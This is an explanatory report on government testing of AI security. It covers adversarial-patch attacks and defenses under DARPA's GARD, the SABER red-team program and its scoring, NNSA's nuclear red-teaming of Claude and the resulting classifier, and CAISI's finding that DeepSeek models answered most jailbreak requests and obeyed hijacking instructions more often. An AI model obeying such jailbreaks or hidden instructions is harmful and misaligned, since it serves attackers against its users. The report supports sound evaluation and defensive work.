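The researchers ran a detector supplied by Armory on 1,000 overhead images from xView, a public data set. They placed a 100-by-100-pixel patch at a random spot in each image and repeated the test three times. The scores below are average precision, which rewards a detector for finding objects and penalizes false detections, with a maximum of 100.

| Defense | No attack | Attacker targets the detector only | Attacker targets the detector and the defense |
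| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| JPEG compression | 23.3 | 15.9 | 8.3 |
| Adversarial training | 22.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Segment and Complete | 27.2 | 23.2 | 22.1 |

The JPEG row shows why the last column matters most. Compressing the image seemed to recover almost half of the performance lost to the attack, but most of that gain disappeared once the attacker took the compression into account. Segment and Complete lost very little when the attacker accounted for it. Applying GARD's formula to its precision scores gives about 0.77, above the goal of 0.7 for the program's second phase, which was under way when the paper appeared. The comparison is rough because the official targets used accuracy and had stricter statistical conditions.

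GARD's companion score would be about 9, against a goal of 2, but that overstates how good the defense is. Adversarial training, the existing method used as the baseline, had barely helped, so almost any real gain would look large by comparison. Liu and colleagues had also trained that baseline for only ten passes through the data because of the computation required.

The physical test was much smaller. On 138 APRICOT photographs, the defense cut the number of successful attacks from 11 (7.97%) to three (2.17%). The result is encouraging, but the researchers had trained the patch finder on APRICOT's other photographs, whose patches were made the same way, so an attacker who makes patches differently might do better. Liu and colleagues also found that the defense weakened as patches became fainter, and they could test it only against the strongest attack they had found.

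### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks continue to expose weaknesses in defenses that look strong against older ones. *ARMOR++* (2026) reports attacks on a detector of faked images that had been hardened by adversarial training. A standard attack fooled the detector 6.1% of the time, while ARMOR++, which uses AI agents to combine several kinds of manipulation, fooled it 19.8% of the time. Against another defense, which randomly resizes each image, the rates were 9.4% and 27.6%.

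These figures may still understate the danger, because nobody had adapted either attack to the defenses. Liu and colleagues' JPEG result shows how much adaptation can matter, since an evaluator who had run only the standard attack would have reported about a third of the failure rate that ARMOR++ found.

Attackers may also need less expertise in future. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) introduced a test of how well AI systems can break published defenses on their own. The same ability could help defenders, who rarely have enough skilled people to attack every new defense before someone relies on it.

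### Who still maintains and uses the tools

GARD's funding ended in fiscal 2024, and its main test platform, Armory, has fared worse than the library it is built on. The original Armory code last changed on January 19, 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software. Two Six restricted that version to GARD's own teams and directed everyone else to a successor, armory-library. The successor's latest version, 24.6.1, probably dates from June 2024. Depscope lists three downloads a week for armory-library. Automated counts like this can miss some uses, but they give no sign of a large community.

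ART has been better maintained. Its public code page, Trusted-AI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*, records changes as late as January 2025. The Linux Foundation hosts the project, so it also doesn't depend on a single DARPA contract.

There is little evidence of use outside defense. *AutoAdvExBench* cites Google's self-study course, so the teaching material reached at least some researchers who study attacks. The entry *IBM Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* in the OECD's catalog of tools for trustworthy AI describes ART but lists no use cases. Liu and colleagues' paper doesn't establish use outside defense, since GARD paid for it. Real use could be much wider, because a company that tests its own product with ART has little reason to announce it.

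### The hand-over to the Pentagon

In March 2024, Matt Turek of DARPA said the agency had given some of GARD's tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the Pentagon. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) quotes him saying the tools could be "customized for DOD use cases and needs". DARPA continued to offer open-source versions to everyone else.

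IBM and a CDAO testing program then built a military adaptation of ART for Pentagon testers, called the Hardened Extension of ART (HEART). The *DATAWorks* page for a 2025 talk on the project lists drones and surveillance among HEART's intended uses. HEART contains a selection of ART's methods, guides for testers and an application for people who write little code. Its code and documentation are public.

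The Pentagon moved the CDAO into its research and engineering office in 2025. Some analysts warned that this could bury the CDAO's work, while a CDAO official said it helped the office move faster, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, also directs readers to GARD's public tools, but no resulting score for a military system seems to have been made public.

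The Pentagon can offer HEART as a free download because its code contains attacks that researchers had mostly published already. An enemy who read a HEART report on the drone's target classifier would learn which of those attacks works on that drone, and at what distance or angle, so officials would very likely treat the report as controlled technical information.

GARD itself published some results. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed* shows that developers added baseline scores from the program's seventh evaluation to the public code in 2023. The testbed team also had to give DARPA the results of its tests on the other teams' defenses, but the public resources listed on DARPA's program page, *GARD*, do not include a ranking of those defenses comparable to TrojAI's leaderboard. Readers comparing the defenses must rely largely on papers by the people who built them.

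Civilian researchers can't fill the gap by running the same tools on public models, because an attack that works on one model often fails on another. In MITRE's photographs, the patches that fooled Faster R-CNN 17% of the time fooled RetinaNet only 5% of the time and the third detector, SSD, almost never. All three were trained on the same public data set, and a military classifier trained on infrared images would differ from them far more.

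## SABER: a DARPA program whose results need permission to publish

Participants in Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a newer DARPA program than GARD, need DARPA's approval before they publish anything about the program. They are to build an AI red team and have it attack military systems that the Pentagon could deploy within one to three years, first self-driving ground vehicles and then drones. GARD's researchers could publish freely partly because DARPA kept them away from military systems.

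### Why laboratory results may mislead

DARPA made its case for the program in the call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). It wrote that published research had mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in controlled settings, which could give a misleading idea of how well the attacks would work in military operations.

They had in mind two assumptions that researchers often make. The first is that the attacker has the model's weights, which a real enemy would have to steal or do without. The second is that the attacker controls exactly what the model receives as input. On a battlefield, the distance, angle, light and weather keep changing, and the sensor's own processing alters the image further.

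DARPA treats the published success rates as an upper bound and calls it an open question whether real attacks would come close to them. MITRE's printed patches fooled detectors much less often in photographs than in digital tests, which gives this view some support.

But the published rates are an upper bound only for attacks on the model itself. A military drone also has sensors, stored data and a process for retraining its model, and an enemy might attack any of them. Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, SABER's program manager, told SIGNAL Media that there are "more areas of vulnerability than just the model". Even if a given attack works less well in the field than in the laboratory, the whole system may be easier to defeat than tests of its model suggest.

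Bastian (2025) wrote more bluntly in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, his slides for prospective bidders, that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". The Pentagon has an established series of cybersecurity tests for its weapons, ending with a team that plays the enemy, but Bastian found no working equivalent for attacks on AI. DARPA concludes on its program page, *SABER*, that the security risks of AI systems in operation remain largely unknown.

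Civilian researchers can study part of the question with their own cameras and printers. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, for example, Woo and Lee (2026) designed patches on a computer and evaluated them against a detector in real-world use. Civilian researchers can't as easily find out what happens to a complete military system when an opponent has to break in first.

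### Two exercises of nine months

SABER's contractors develop the attack techniques, and one contractor combines them into a single toolkit. A government team, which may include national laboratories and federally funded research centers, plans the exercises and carries out the attacks. Other research teams that already work for DARPA or another part of the government supply the vehicles and drones.

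| | First exercise | Second exercise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System | Autonomous ground vehicle | Autonomous helicopter-type drones |
| Likely sensors | Optical, thermal, GPS, lidar and radar | Optical and thermal |
| Red team's aim | Lower the vehicle's average speed toward its goal | Lower the share of reconnaissance or strike missions that succeed |
| Planned location | Seattle | West Point, New York |

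Each exercise lasts nine months and has four experiments of about a week each, in months one, three, six and nine. DARPA will not give the red team passwords or model weights in advance, or plant backdoors for it to use. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), which answers bidders' questions, says the experiments will also compare levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to almost none.

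The attacks must work through the system's AI, for instance by corrupting the data that a vehicle's vision model learns from rather than by seizing control of the steering directly. This rule keeps SABER from becoming an ordinary hacking exercise, and any loss of speed should therefore reflect a weakness in the AI or in whatever supplies its data.

The experiment in month one may be the most useful to outsiders, because it is the closest thing in the program to a field test of attacks that researchers have already published. The red team will have only existing techniques, since DARPA wants a baseline for judging the contractors' new tools. The later experiments measure how much those tools add.

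### How DARPA scores the red team

DARPA measures progress with the AI Red Team Effectiveness metric, or ARTE:

ARTE = 1/(θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

- **P** is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. If a vehicle that normally averages 20 mph manages only 10 mph, P is 0.5.
- **T** is the time needed to create and deliver the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
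- **C** is the cost of doing so, scaled the same way.
- **θP, θT and θC** are weights that express how much each of these matters in the exercise. On Bastian's slides they add up to one.

A good attack does a lot of damage quickly and cheaply, so it has low values of P, T and C and a high ARTE. In an invented example, each weight is one third, and the first experiment gives P = 0.5, T = 0.2 and C = 0.3. The weighted sum is 1/3, so ARTE is 3. The contractors then improve the attack until the vehicle keeps only a quarter of its normal speed. This lowers both P and the weighted sum to 0.25 and raises ARTE to 4.

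That is a 33% increase. DARPA's targets are 10% above the baseline in month three, 20% in month six and 40% in month nine, so even this much stronger attack would miss the month-nine target. To reach 4.2, the team would have to reduce P to about 0.21. Or it could leave the vehicle at half speed and make the attack faster and cheaper, cutting T and C from a combined 0.5 to about 0.21.

ARTE also depends on the weights. If performance counted for 0.6 and time and cost for 0.2 each, the improvement from P = 0.5 to P = 0.25 would raise ARTE by 60%, from 2.5 to 4. DARPA may change the weights between the ground and air exercises, and it will decide how to scale time and cost only after each baseline experiment.

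Outsiders would therefore learn very little about how vulnerable the vehicle is from an announcement that the red team had met its 40% target. To judge that, they would need to know P, the test conditions, and what access the attackers had. But P is the figure DARPA has the strongest reason to withhold, because it describes how a military system performs under attack.

Bastian's slides confusingly describe the inverse of the score as a proxy for operational security risk, even though the inverse gets smaller as the attack gets better. In the example, it drops from 0.33 to 0.25 while the danger to the vehicle grows. Anyone who eventually sees a SABER risk figure will need to check whether a higher number means more risk or less.

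### Who may take part

SABER is a Secret-level program. DARPA told bidders that test events would require access to at least controlled unclassified information (CUI), and probably to information at a higher level. In another answer, it said everyone taking part in the exercises would need at least a Secret clearance.

Lead contractors had to be American organizations with at least three managers who were US citizens and held final Secret clearances. The call for proposals gave them 90 days after the award to have enough cleared premises and an accredited classified computer system, but the later answers required them to be able to store Secret data before the award. One bidder warned that approval for a new classified facility could take more than six months. Few university departments could lead a project on these terms, though they could join as subcontractors.

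| Participant | What DARPA allows |
| --- | --- |
| US citizen with a Secret clearance | Full participation, including the exercises |
| US citizen without a clearance | Possibly some unclassified research |
| Permanent resident of the United States | Some role outside the CUI and classified work, but not as the project's lead researcher |
| Foreign student or professor without permanent residency or similar status | None |
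| Foreign organization | None |

The Indian doctoral student in the earlier hypothetical example could not work on SABER. A classmate with a green card could, but DARPA told universities that they would need a plan to keep non-citizens away from anything classified. That might be hard for a small laboratory whose members share offices, computers and weekly meetings.

SABER's security classification guide, which lists what is classified, is itself CUI. DARPA sent it only to eligible organizations that asked for it by March 31, 2025, 19 days after the call came out. Their requests had to include evidence of a cybersecurity assessment. A lead contractor could pass the guide to a subcontractor only after verifying that the subcontractor's computers met the rules for CUI.

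If a contractor never publishes a paper on its work, a civilian researcher cannot tell whether officials classified the results, DARPA refused permission to publish, or nobody wrote a paper.

### Permission to publish, and DARPA's reason

DARPA decided before it received any proposals that SABER was not fundamental research. It told bidders that "any potential publication" would need its review and approval before submission. When a bidder asked whether university subcontractors could do fundamental research without publication restrictions, DARPA repeated this position. Carter's 2010 memo allows the parties to negotiate whether subcontracted research is treated as fundamental, but DARPA gave no sign that it would do so for SABER.

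The rule covers unclassified work too. DARPA expected teams could probably do "a good amount" of their research in unclassified settings between exercises. A university group might spend those months testing a new technique on a public model with public data, much as GARD's teams did, and would still need permission to publish its findings. DARPA's first notice of the program, *Future Program* (2025), carries a purchasing code for applied research. The code isn't the same as a budget category, but Carter's memo normally leaves applied research on a campus unrestricted.

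DARPA explained that it expected either that fundamental research could not meet the program's goals, or that the work was highly likely to disclose the performance characteristics of military systems or manufacturing technologies critical to defense. The second alternative closely follows the exception in Carter's memo. DARPA did not say which of the two was its reason.

The concern about performance clearly applies to the exercises, since the Pentagon might field the vehicles and drones before anyone fixes their weaknesses. It applies much less to a technique that a contractor has tried only on a public model.

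Another reason for secrecy, which DARPA did not mention in its explanation, is that the red team's tools could also serve as weapons. DARPA confirmed that ways of attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones were "certainly within scope". The organizations it hoped would take over the results were US Cyber Command, the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), and an Army office that provides simulated threats for training and testing. A foreign government that obtained the toolkit could learn how to attack American vehicles and how to protect its own from the same methods.

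Withholding the toolkit and the detailed procedures is therefore easy to justify. But officials could partly answer DARPA's general question, whether attacks from the open literature still work in the field, without naming a weapon. For example, they could repeat the baseline tests on a commercial drone and publish those results. Contractors may already have something suitable, because DARPA advised them to be ready to supply their own stand-ins for the systems under test. Publishing an average over SABER's own systems would be less safe, since with only two exercises an informed reader might work out the individual results.

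### What civilian researchers could learn from the results

SABER covers discriminative models, which interpret data, for example by recognizing an obstacle in a camera image. It excludes generative models, which produce text or images, and DARPA told a bidder that no language models would be in scope. The results would therefore add little to the search for hidden behaviors in chatbots. They would matter more to the makers of driverless cars, delivery drones and warehouse robots, which also rely on cameras and vision models in rain and bad light.

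DARPA also limited SABER to assessing vulnerabilities. Making the tested systems more robust is outside the program, although DARPA promised their developers feedback. A car company could learn from SABER which attacks to worry about, but not how to defend against them. GARD was more useful to civilians in this respect because it funded defenses and released the tools for testing them.

It is also unclear how well two test systems can represent others. Bastian argued that the two differ so much in viewpoint, sensors and movement that the red team's procedures should carry over to new battlefield systems. The research organization RAND was more cautious in its own study of attacks on military AI. Its researchers described such attacks as specific to the model, and offered their success rates as context because they had tried only a few of the many possible combinations of model and attack.

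RAND's caution seems right for success rates, because two exercises can't establish how often attacks would succeed against vehicles in general. But a single well-documented success would prove that a determined team can make a known attack work outdoors against a complete system whose internals it hasn't seen. A single failure would prove less, because another team might have done better, but repeated failures would give civilian researchers a reason to doubt that laboratory success rates reflect the real danger.

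Either finding would affect what researchers outside the defense sector work on. Many published defenses are designed to stop attackers who know the model completely and can change every pixel of its input. If the field tests showed that such attackers are rare and that most of the damage comes through poisoned training data or disrupted sensors, researchers could work on those problems instead. Without the results, they have to guess or pay for their own field trials.

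### Contracts and public output so far

SABER started later than planned. DARPA first set a proposal deadline of May 6, 2025, and told bidders to expect a start in early November. It then extended the deadline to June 3, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Deadline extended on project to determine vulnerability of military AI systems*. The first known contracts date from February 2026.

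| Contractor | Amount | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BAE Systems | $3.9 million | Awarded February 1, 2026 |
| Lockheed Martin | $4.7 million | Announced February 2026 |
| Kitware, with Scientific Systems Company | $4 million over two years | Announced May 4, 2026 |

The BAE award appears in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of the official notice. The notice describes the research as too uncertain for a fixed-price contract but gives no details of BAE's task. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports the Lockheed contract and says more awards may follow. The three contracts total about $12.6 million. None of these announcements identifies the company that will assemble the toolkit.

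Kitware (2026) has disclosed the most of the three. It announced that it would lead development of physical-world attack techniques, write software and take part in field tests. Its press release opens with a promise to "protect against" attacks, and the trade magazine's headline describes Lockheed and BAE as defending military AI. Both overstate the defensive side of the work, since DARPA excluded work on defenses. The contractors are developing attacks, and their findings may lead to better protection if someone else acts on them.

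It is too early to tell from the lack of published results how DARPA will use its power over publication. If the program's 24 months began with the February contracts, the first exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the second from March to November 2027. By October 2026, the red team would have finished the baseline experiment and perhaps one more. The date of Kitware's announcement makes a later start plausible, in which case the team would have even less to report by then.

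DARPA has so far released only material about the program's plans. The call for proposals, the answers to bidders and Bastian's slides, which carry Distribution Statement A, are public, and together they give a fairly complete account of the design and scoring. The program page lists no papers, data or code, and no result from either exercise appears to be public. The public documents contain no commitment to release the baseline results or the toolkit, and no date for doing so.

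A SABER contractor might still get a general paper approved. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a paper from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, presents AI red-teaming as a specialized form of the red-teaming long used in cybersecurity. The Pentagon paid for the work and approved it for unlimited distribution. The subject alone evidently doesn't prevent publication, but a paper this general would not reveal whether an attack stops a real vehicle.

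In DARPA's announcement of the program, *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian said that "our warfighters deserve to know the AI they're using is secure". In keeping with that priority, the government team is to compile its procedures and lessons learned and share them to help other organizations adopt the technology, and all the recipients DARPA has named are military.

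## Nuclear-risk testing of commercial models

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the US nuclear arsenal and works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Since 2024, its experts have tested Anthropic's Claude models to see whether a chatbot could help someone build one. They keep their results at least as secret as SABER's, and even Anthropic sees only summaries. But their work led to a filter that Anthropic runs on some conversations with Claude.

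### Restricted Data

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the start, while most other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The act calls the nuclear information Restricted Data. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations covers "all data concerning the design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing special nuclear material and on using it to generate energy. Officials presume that new information of this kind is classified until the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification decides otherwise.

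The definition, read literally, would cover much of the civilian nuclear industry. The department therefore presumes that basic science and most information about civilian power reactors are unclassified, while detailed weapon designs are restricted. For anything new, the director must consider whether the information is already widely known, whether it would help another country or a terrorist group, and whether publication would benefit the public. The ordinary rules against classifying information to prevent embarrassment or in cases of significant doubt also apply, but Restricted Data has no automatic release date.

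People often call such information "born secret", whoever produces it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, however, only the Energy Secretary or the Deputy Secretary can classify nuclear information generated without a government contract, and only in writing. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, though it need not reveal details. A company's new nuclear information can therefore fit the definition as soon as an employee writes it down, before anyone has formally classified it.

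This makes it risky for a company to write its own nuclear-risk test for a chatbot. Retired weapons designers hired to help could commit a crime by telling their new colleagues what they know. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* forbids current and former officials and contractors to knowingly pass such data to unauthorized people. Physicists who had never held a clearance could write questions from textbooks, but harder, more useful questions would be more likely to have answers that count as Restricted Data.

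Publishing the exam would add to the risk. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who discloses Restricted Data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation faces up to ten years in prison, or up to life if they intend that result. A company that published an exam in good faith might well have a defense, but its lawyers would probably advise against relying on it.

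The company couldn't ask a government expert to check its answers either. The Code of Federal Regulations bars people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature, because confirmation can cause more damage than the original publication. Grading a chatbot's answer would raise the same problem, since the grade would show the company, and perhaps later the public, which parts were right.

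### From a secret test to a filter

NNSA and Anthropic dealt with these limits by dividing the work. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the company's August 2025 announcement, describes most of the process:

1. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* adds that they used Top Secret Amazon cloud servers that the Energy Department already had.
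2. NNSA gave Anthropic high-level metrics and guidance, but not the detailed results.
3. NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.
4. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.
5. Anthropic generated artificial test prompts, ran the classifier on them and sent NNSA the scores. NNSA checked whether the scores matched the expected labels, and Anthropic revised the classifier and repeated the test.
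6. Anthropic began running the classifier on a percentage of real Claude conversations.

In the third step, which made the rest possible, NNSA wrote the indicators at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to receive them. The list may still be classified, and Anthropic did not print it in the announcement. But a list of warning signs can be much less sensitive than the technical knowledge behind it, because it can describe what a worrying request looks like without giving the answer.

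NNSA and Anthropic settled on artificial prompts for the fifth step because NNSA could not hand over classified material and Anthropic did not want to show the government its users' conversations. Anthropic generated the prompts from examples that NNSA supplied.

### How well the classifier worked

Anthropic reports that in this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Together, these figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* puts the total at more than 300, so the test probably had around 220 concerning prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only around 80 benign ones.

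Eighty benign prompts are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would make no errors on such a test almost half the time. An error-free result is compatible even with a rate of nearly 4% at the 95% confidence level. This matters because almost everyone who asks a chatbot about nuclear subjects is harmless. If Claude had 100,000 harmless conversations about them and ten dangerous ones, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 1,000 false flags, along with nine or ten correct ones.

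The 94.8% may also overstate how well the classifier would do on new prompts. Anthropic revised the classifier after NNSA's feedback on the test scores and then repeated the cycle, which could have tuned it to prompts of that kind. Anthropic doesn't describe a final check on prompts it hadn't used in this process, like NIST's holdout sets in TrojAI.

Real conversations were harder to classify than the artificial prompts. Anthropic concedes that the prompts were clear examples, whereas actual traffic was "more complex and surprising". When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly labeled them harmless.

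Anthropic's evidence that the classifier catches real attempts comes from its own red team. Some members who didn't know the classifier was running sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts, and the classifier flagged them. This was a fair blind test, but Anthropic doesn't report how many prompts there were or whether anyone tried to disguise their purpose, as a serious proliferator presumably would. Anthropic also says the classifier performed well on real traffic, but gives no detection or false-alarm rate for that traffic.

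Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, so that other companies could build similar filters with NNSA. Those companies would still need the indicators and NNSA's approval to receive them. The announcement named no company that had adopted the method.

### What the system cards disclose

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model, describing the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, treats biological and nuclear weapons very differently.

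| | Biological risk | Nuclear and radiological risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester | Anthropic and several named partners | NNSA |
| Method | Described test by test | Described only as a structured evaluation process |
| Standard for concern | Published for many of the tests | Not published |
| Results | Mostly published, with some sensitive ones withheld | Not published |

In one biological trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk and that 2.8 or less would be acceptable. Readers can object that the groups were small or the limit too generous, but they can't examine the nuclear results in the same way because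 that section is a single paragraph with no scores.

Anthropic judged Opus 4 to be far from the point at which a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state program with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but nearly all the evidence for this in the model's system card concerns biology.

Anthropic's November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 repeats the nuclear paragraph almost word for word, while its biology section has several new tests. The paragraph refers to a February 2024 partnership to evaluate "our AI models", but doesn't state that NNSA tested Opus 4.5 before or after its release. Anthropic ran no nuclear tests of its own, so a reader can't tell whether anyone had checked the released model's nuclear knowledge.

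In 2026, Anthropic began publishing Risk Reports in addition to its system cards, and it expects to issue them every three to six months. The February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 still has a section on CBRN risks in its account of the decision to release the model. The Risk Reports go beyond the system cards, according to the first report, so anyone following a particular risk now has to check both.

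The summary of Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives an example of outside testing without nuclear secrecy. It names METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, as an outside tester and reports that METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's assessment. Readers don't have to depend entirely on the developer's account, because METR also publishes research under its own name, which NNSA's experts have much less freedom to do.

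OpenAI itself tested o3-mini's nuclear knowledge, using only unclassified information, and published the scores in the model's January 2025 system card. It acknowledged that relying on unclassified information limited what it could conclude and that a full assessment would require working with the Energy Department. Outsiders therefore learned more about OpenAI's test than about NNSA's, but OpenAI's test was less relevant to the hardest parts of building a weapon. In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risk from its formally tracked categories to a list for further research.

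The CBRN label can give a misleading impression of how much nuclear testing other developers disclose. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared what seven companies had published about biological and chemical tests. It found high detail for Claude Opus 4, moderate detail for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and nothing for DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic and Google both reported this work under the CBRN heading, but the ratings don't measure the quality of any nuclear testing.

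### Protection that outsiders have to take on trust

The best argument for the arrangement is that the alternatives are worse. Anthropic couldn't lawfully obtain the knowledge it would need to write a thorough test, and publishing NNSA's questions and answers could teach people what the test is meant to keep from them. The arrangement lets people who already know the secrets examine the model, and the company can act on their advice without learning the secrets. The filter can protect the public even if nobody outside NNSA and the company sees the test. SABER has no comparable way to get advice to the makers of civilian vehicles.

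Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute with a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise security theater. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. WIRED is also doubtful, noting that the original nuclear weapons science is 80 years old and that North Korea built a bomb without a chatbot's help.

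Khlaaf may be right about current models, but her argument has gaps. Restricted Data stays classified after a leak, so some of it could be on the public internet and in a model's training data. A sufficiently capable model might also work out restricted information from open science, or help a user put scattered public facts together. NNSA's tests are probably the best evidence of whether Claude can do either. The results would greatly strengthen Khlaaf's criticism if the experts found nothing of concern, or the case for the filter if they found real help with a weapon. Outsiders don't know what the experts found, so they can't settle the argument.

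There is reason to want more evidence than Anthropic's and NNSA's word. Anthropic benefits commercially if customers and regulators think Claude is safe. NNSA isn't purely detached either, since the partnership has also looked for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). This doesn't suggest that either has misreported anything. But outside researchers can't repeat the test, and they can't easily probe the classifier, because it runs on only part of Claude's traffic and a user may not know when it has flagged a conversation.

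NNSA and Anthropic could probably disclose more without revealing anything about weapons. They could list the models NNSA tested, with the dates, and state whether it tested them with their safeguards removed. Publishing a verdict on each model would need more care, because a proliferator could learn from a public warning which model gives real help. Anthropic could also publish the false-alarm rate on real traffic and the roughly 80 benign test prompts, which it says concern subjects such as energy, medicine and policy. Other researchers could then check whether the prompts resemble the questions that students and engineers ask.

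## Government testing of frontier models and the 2026 halt to public reports

The law on nuclear secrets kept NNSA's experts from publishing their tests of Claude, but the government's main tester of AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is freer to publish. CAISI is a small civilian unit of NIST, within the Commerce Department, that tests the most advanced models, known as frontier models, for dangerous abilities such as hacking, often before release. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it early in Trump's second term. CAISI published detailed reports on several models until June 2026, when White House officials reportedly told it to stop.

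### The DeepSeek evaluation

In September 2025, CAISI released an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared them with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, or standardized tests. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

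| Subject | Main result |
| --- | --- |
| Ability | The best US model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model, V3.1 |
| Cost | One US model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the US models |
| Agent hijacking (malicious instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads) | Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to obey than those built on US frontier models |
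| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |

The jailbreak result is the most useful of these to a company choosing a model because it gives both rates. The hijacking result is only a ratio, which could describe a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%, and those would call for very different precautions. The cost figure covers only one American model, so it doesn't show that American models were cheaper in general.

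Lutnick's department also had an interest in the outcome. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and Lutnick presented this evaluation as clear evidence that "American AI dominates". This interest doesn't make the scores wrong, but it helps explain why the public saw them and not others.

### More than 40 evaluations, few of them public

CAISI published at least two more model evaluations before June 2026. One, released in December 2025, included an expanded test of how often models repeat party talking points (CAISI, 2025). Another, released in May 2026, covered DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI also described its research on agent hijacking in a public post.

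On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced, unreleased models.

NIST did not list the more than 40 evaluations, so outsiders can't calculate what share of them the three published reports cover. The share would be very low if each report covered one evaluation, but a report may cover several. The first DeepSeek report covered seven models, which would be seven evaluations if CAISI counts each model separately.

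CAISI was also reticent about American models well before June. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreed to give NIST access to their major new models, but the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The companies took part voluntarily. Developers frequently gave CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and a company that does this before a product launch has good reason to want confidentiality.

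The May agreements brought CAISI closer to the security agencies. They allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government may take part. These evaluators regularly give CAISI feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, an interagency group of experts that CAISI convenes.

Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the tests would take place in classified environments, but NIST wrote only that the agreements "support" such testing. The difference affects publication because a result from a classified system would normally need a security review first, whereas CAISI could release a score from an ordinary cloud server fairly easily if the developer agreed.

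### Executive Order 14409

By the spring of 2026, several agencies wanted a role in testing frontier models. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, had access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was holding back because of its hacking abilities. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that CAISI also had access, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, did not. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models.

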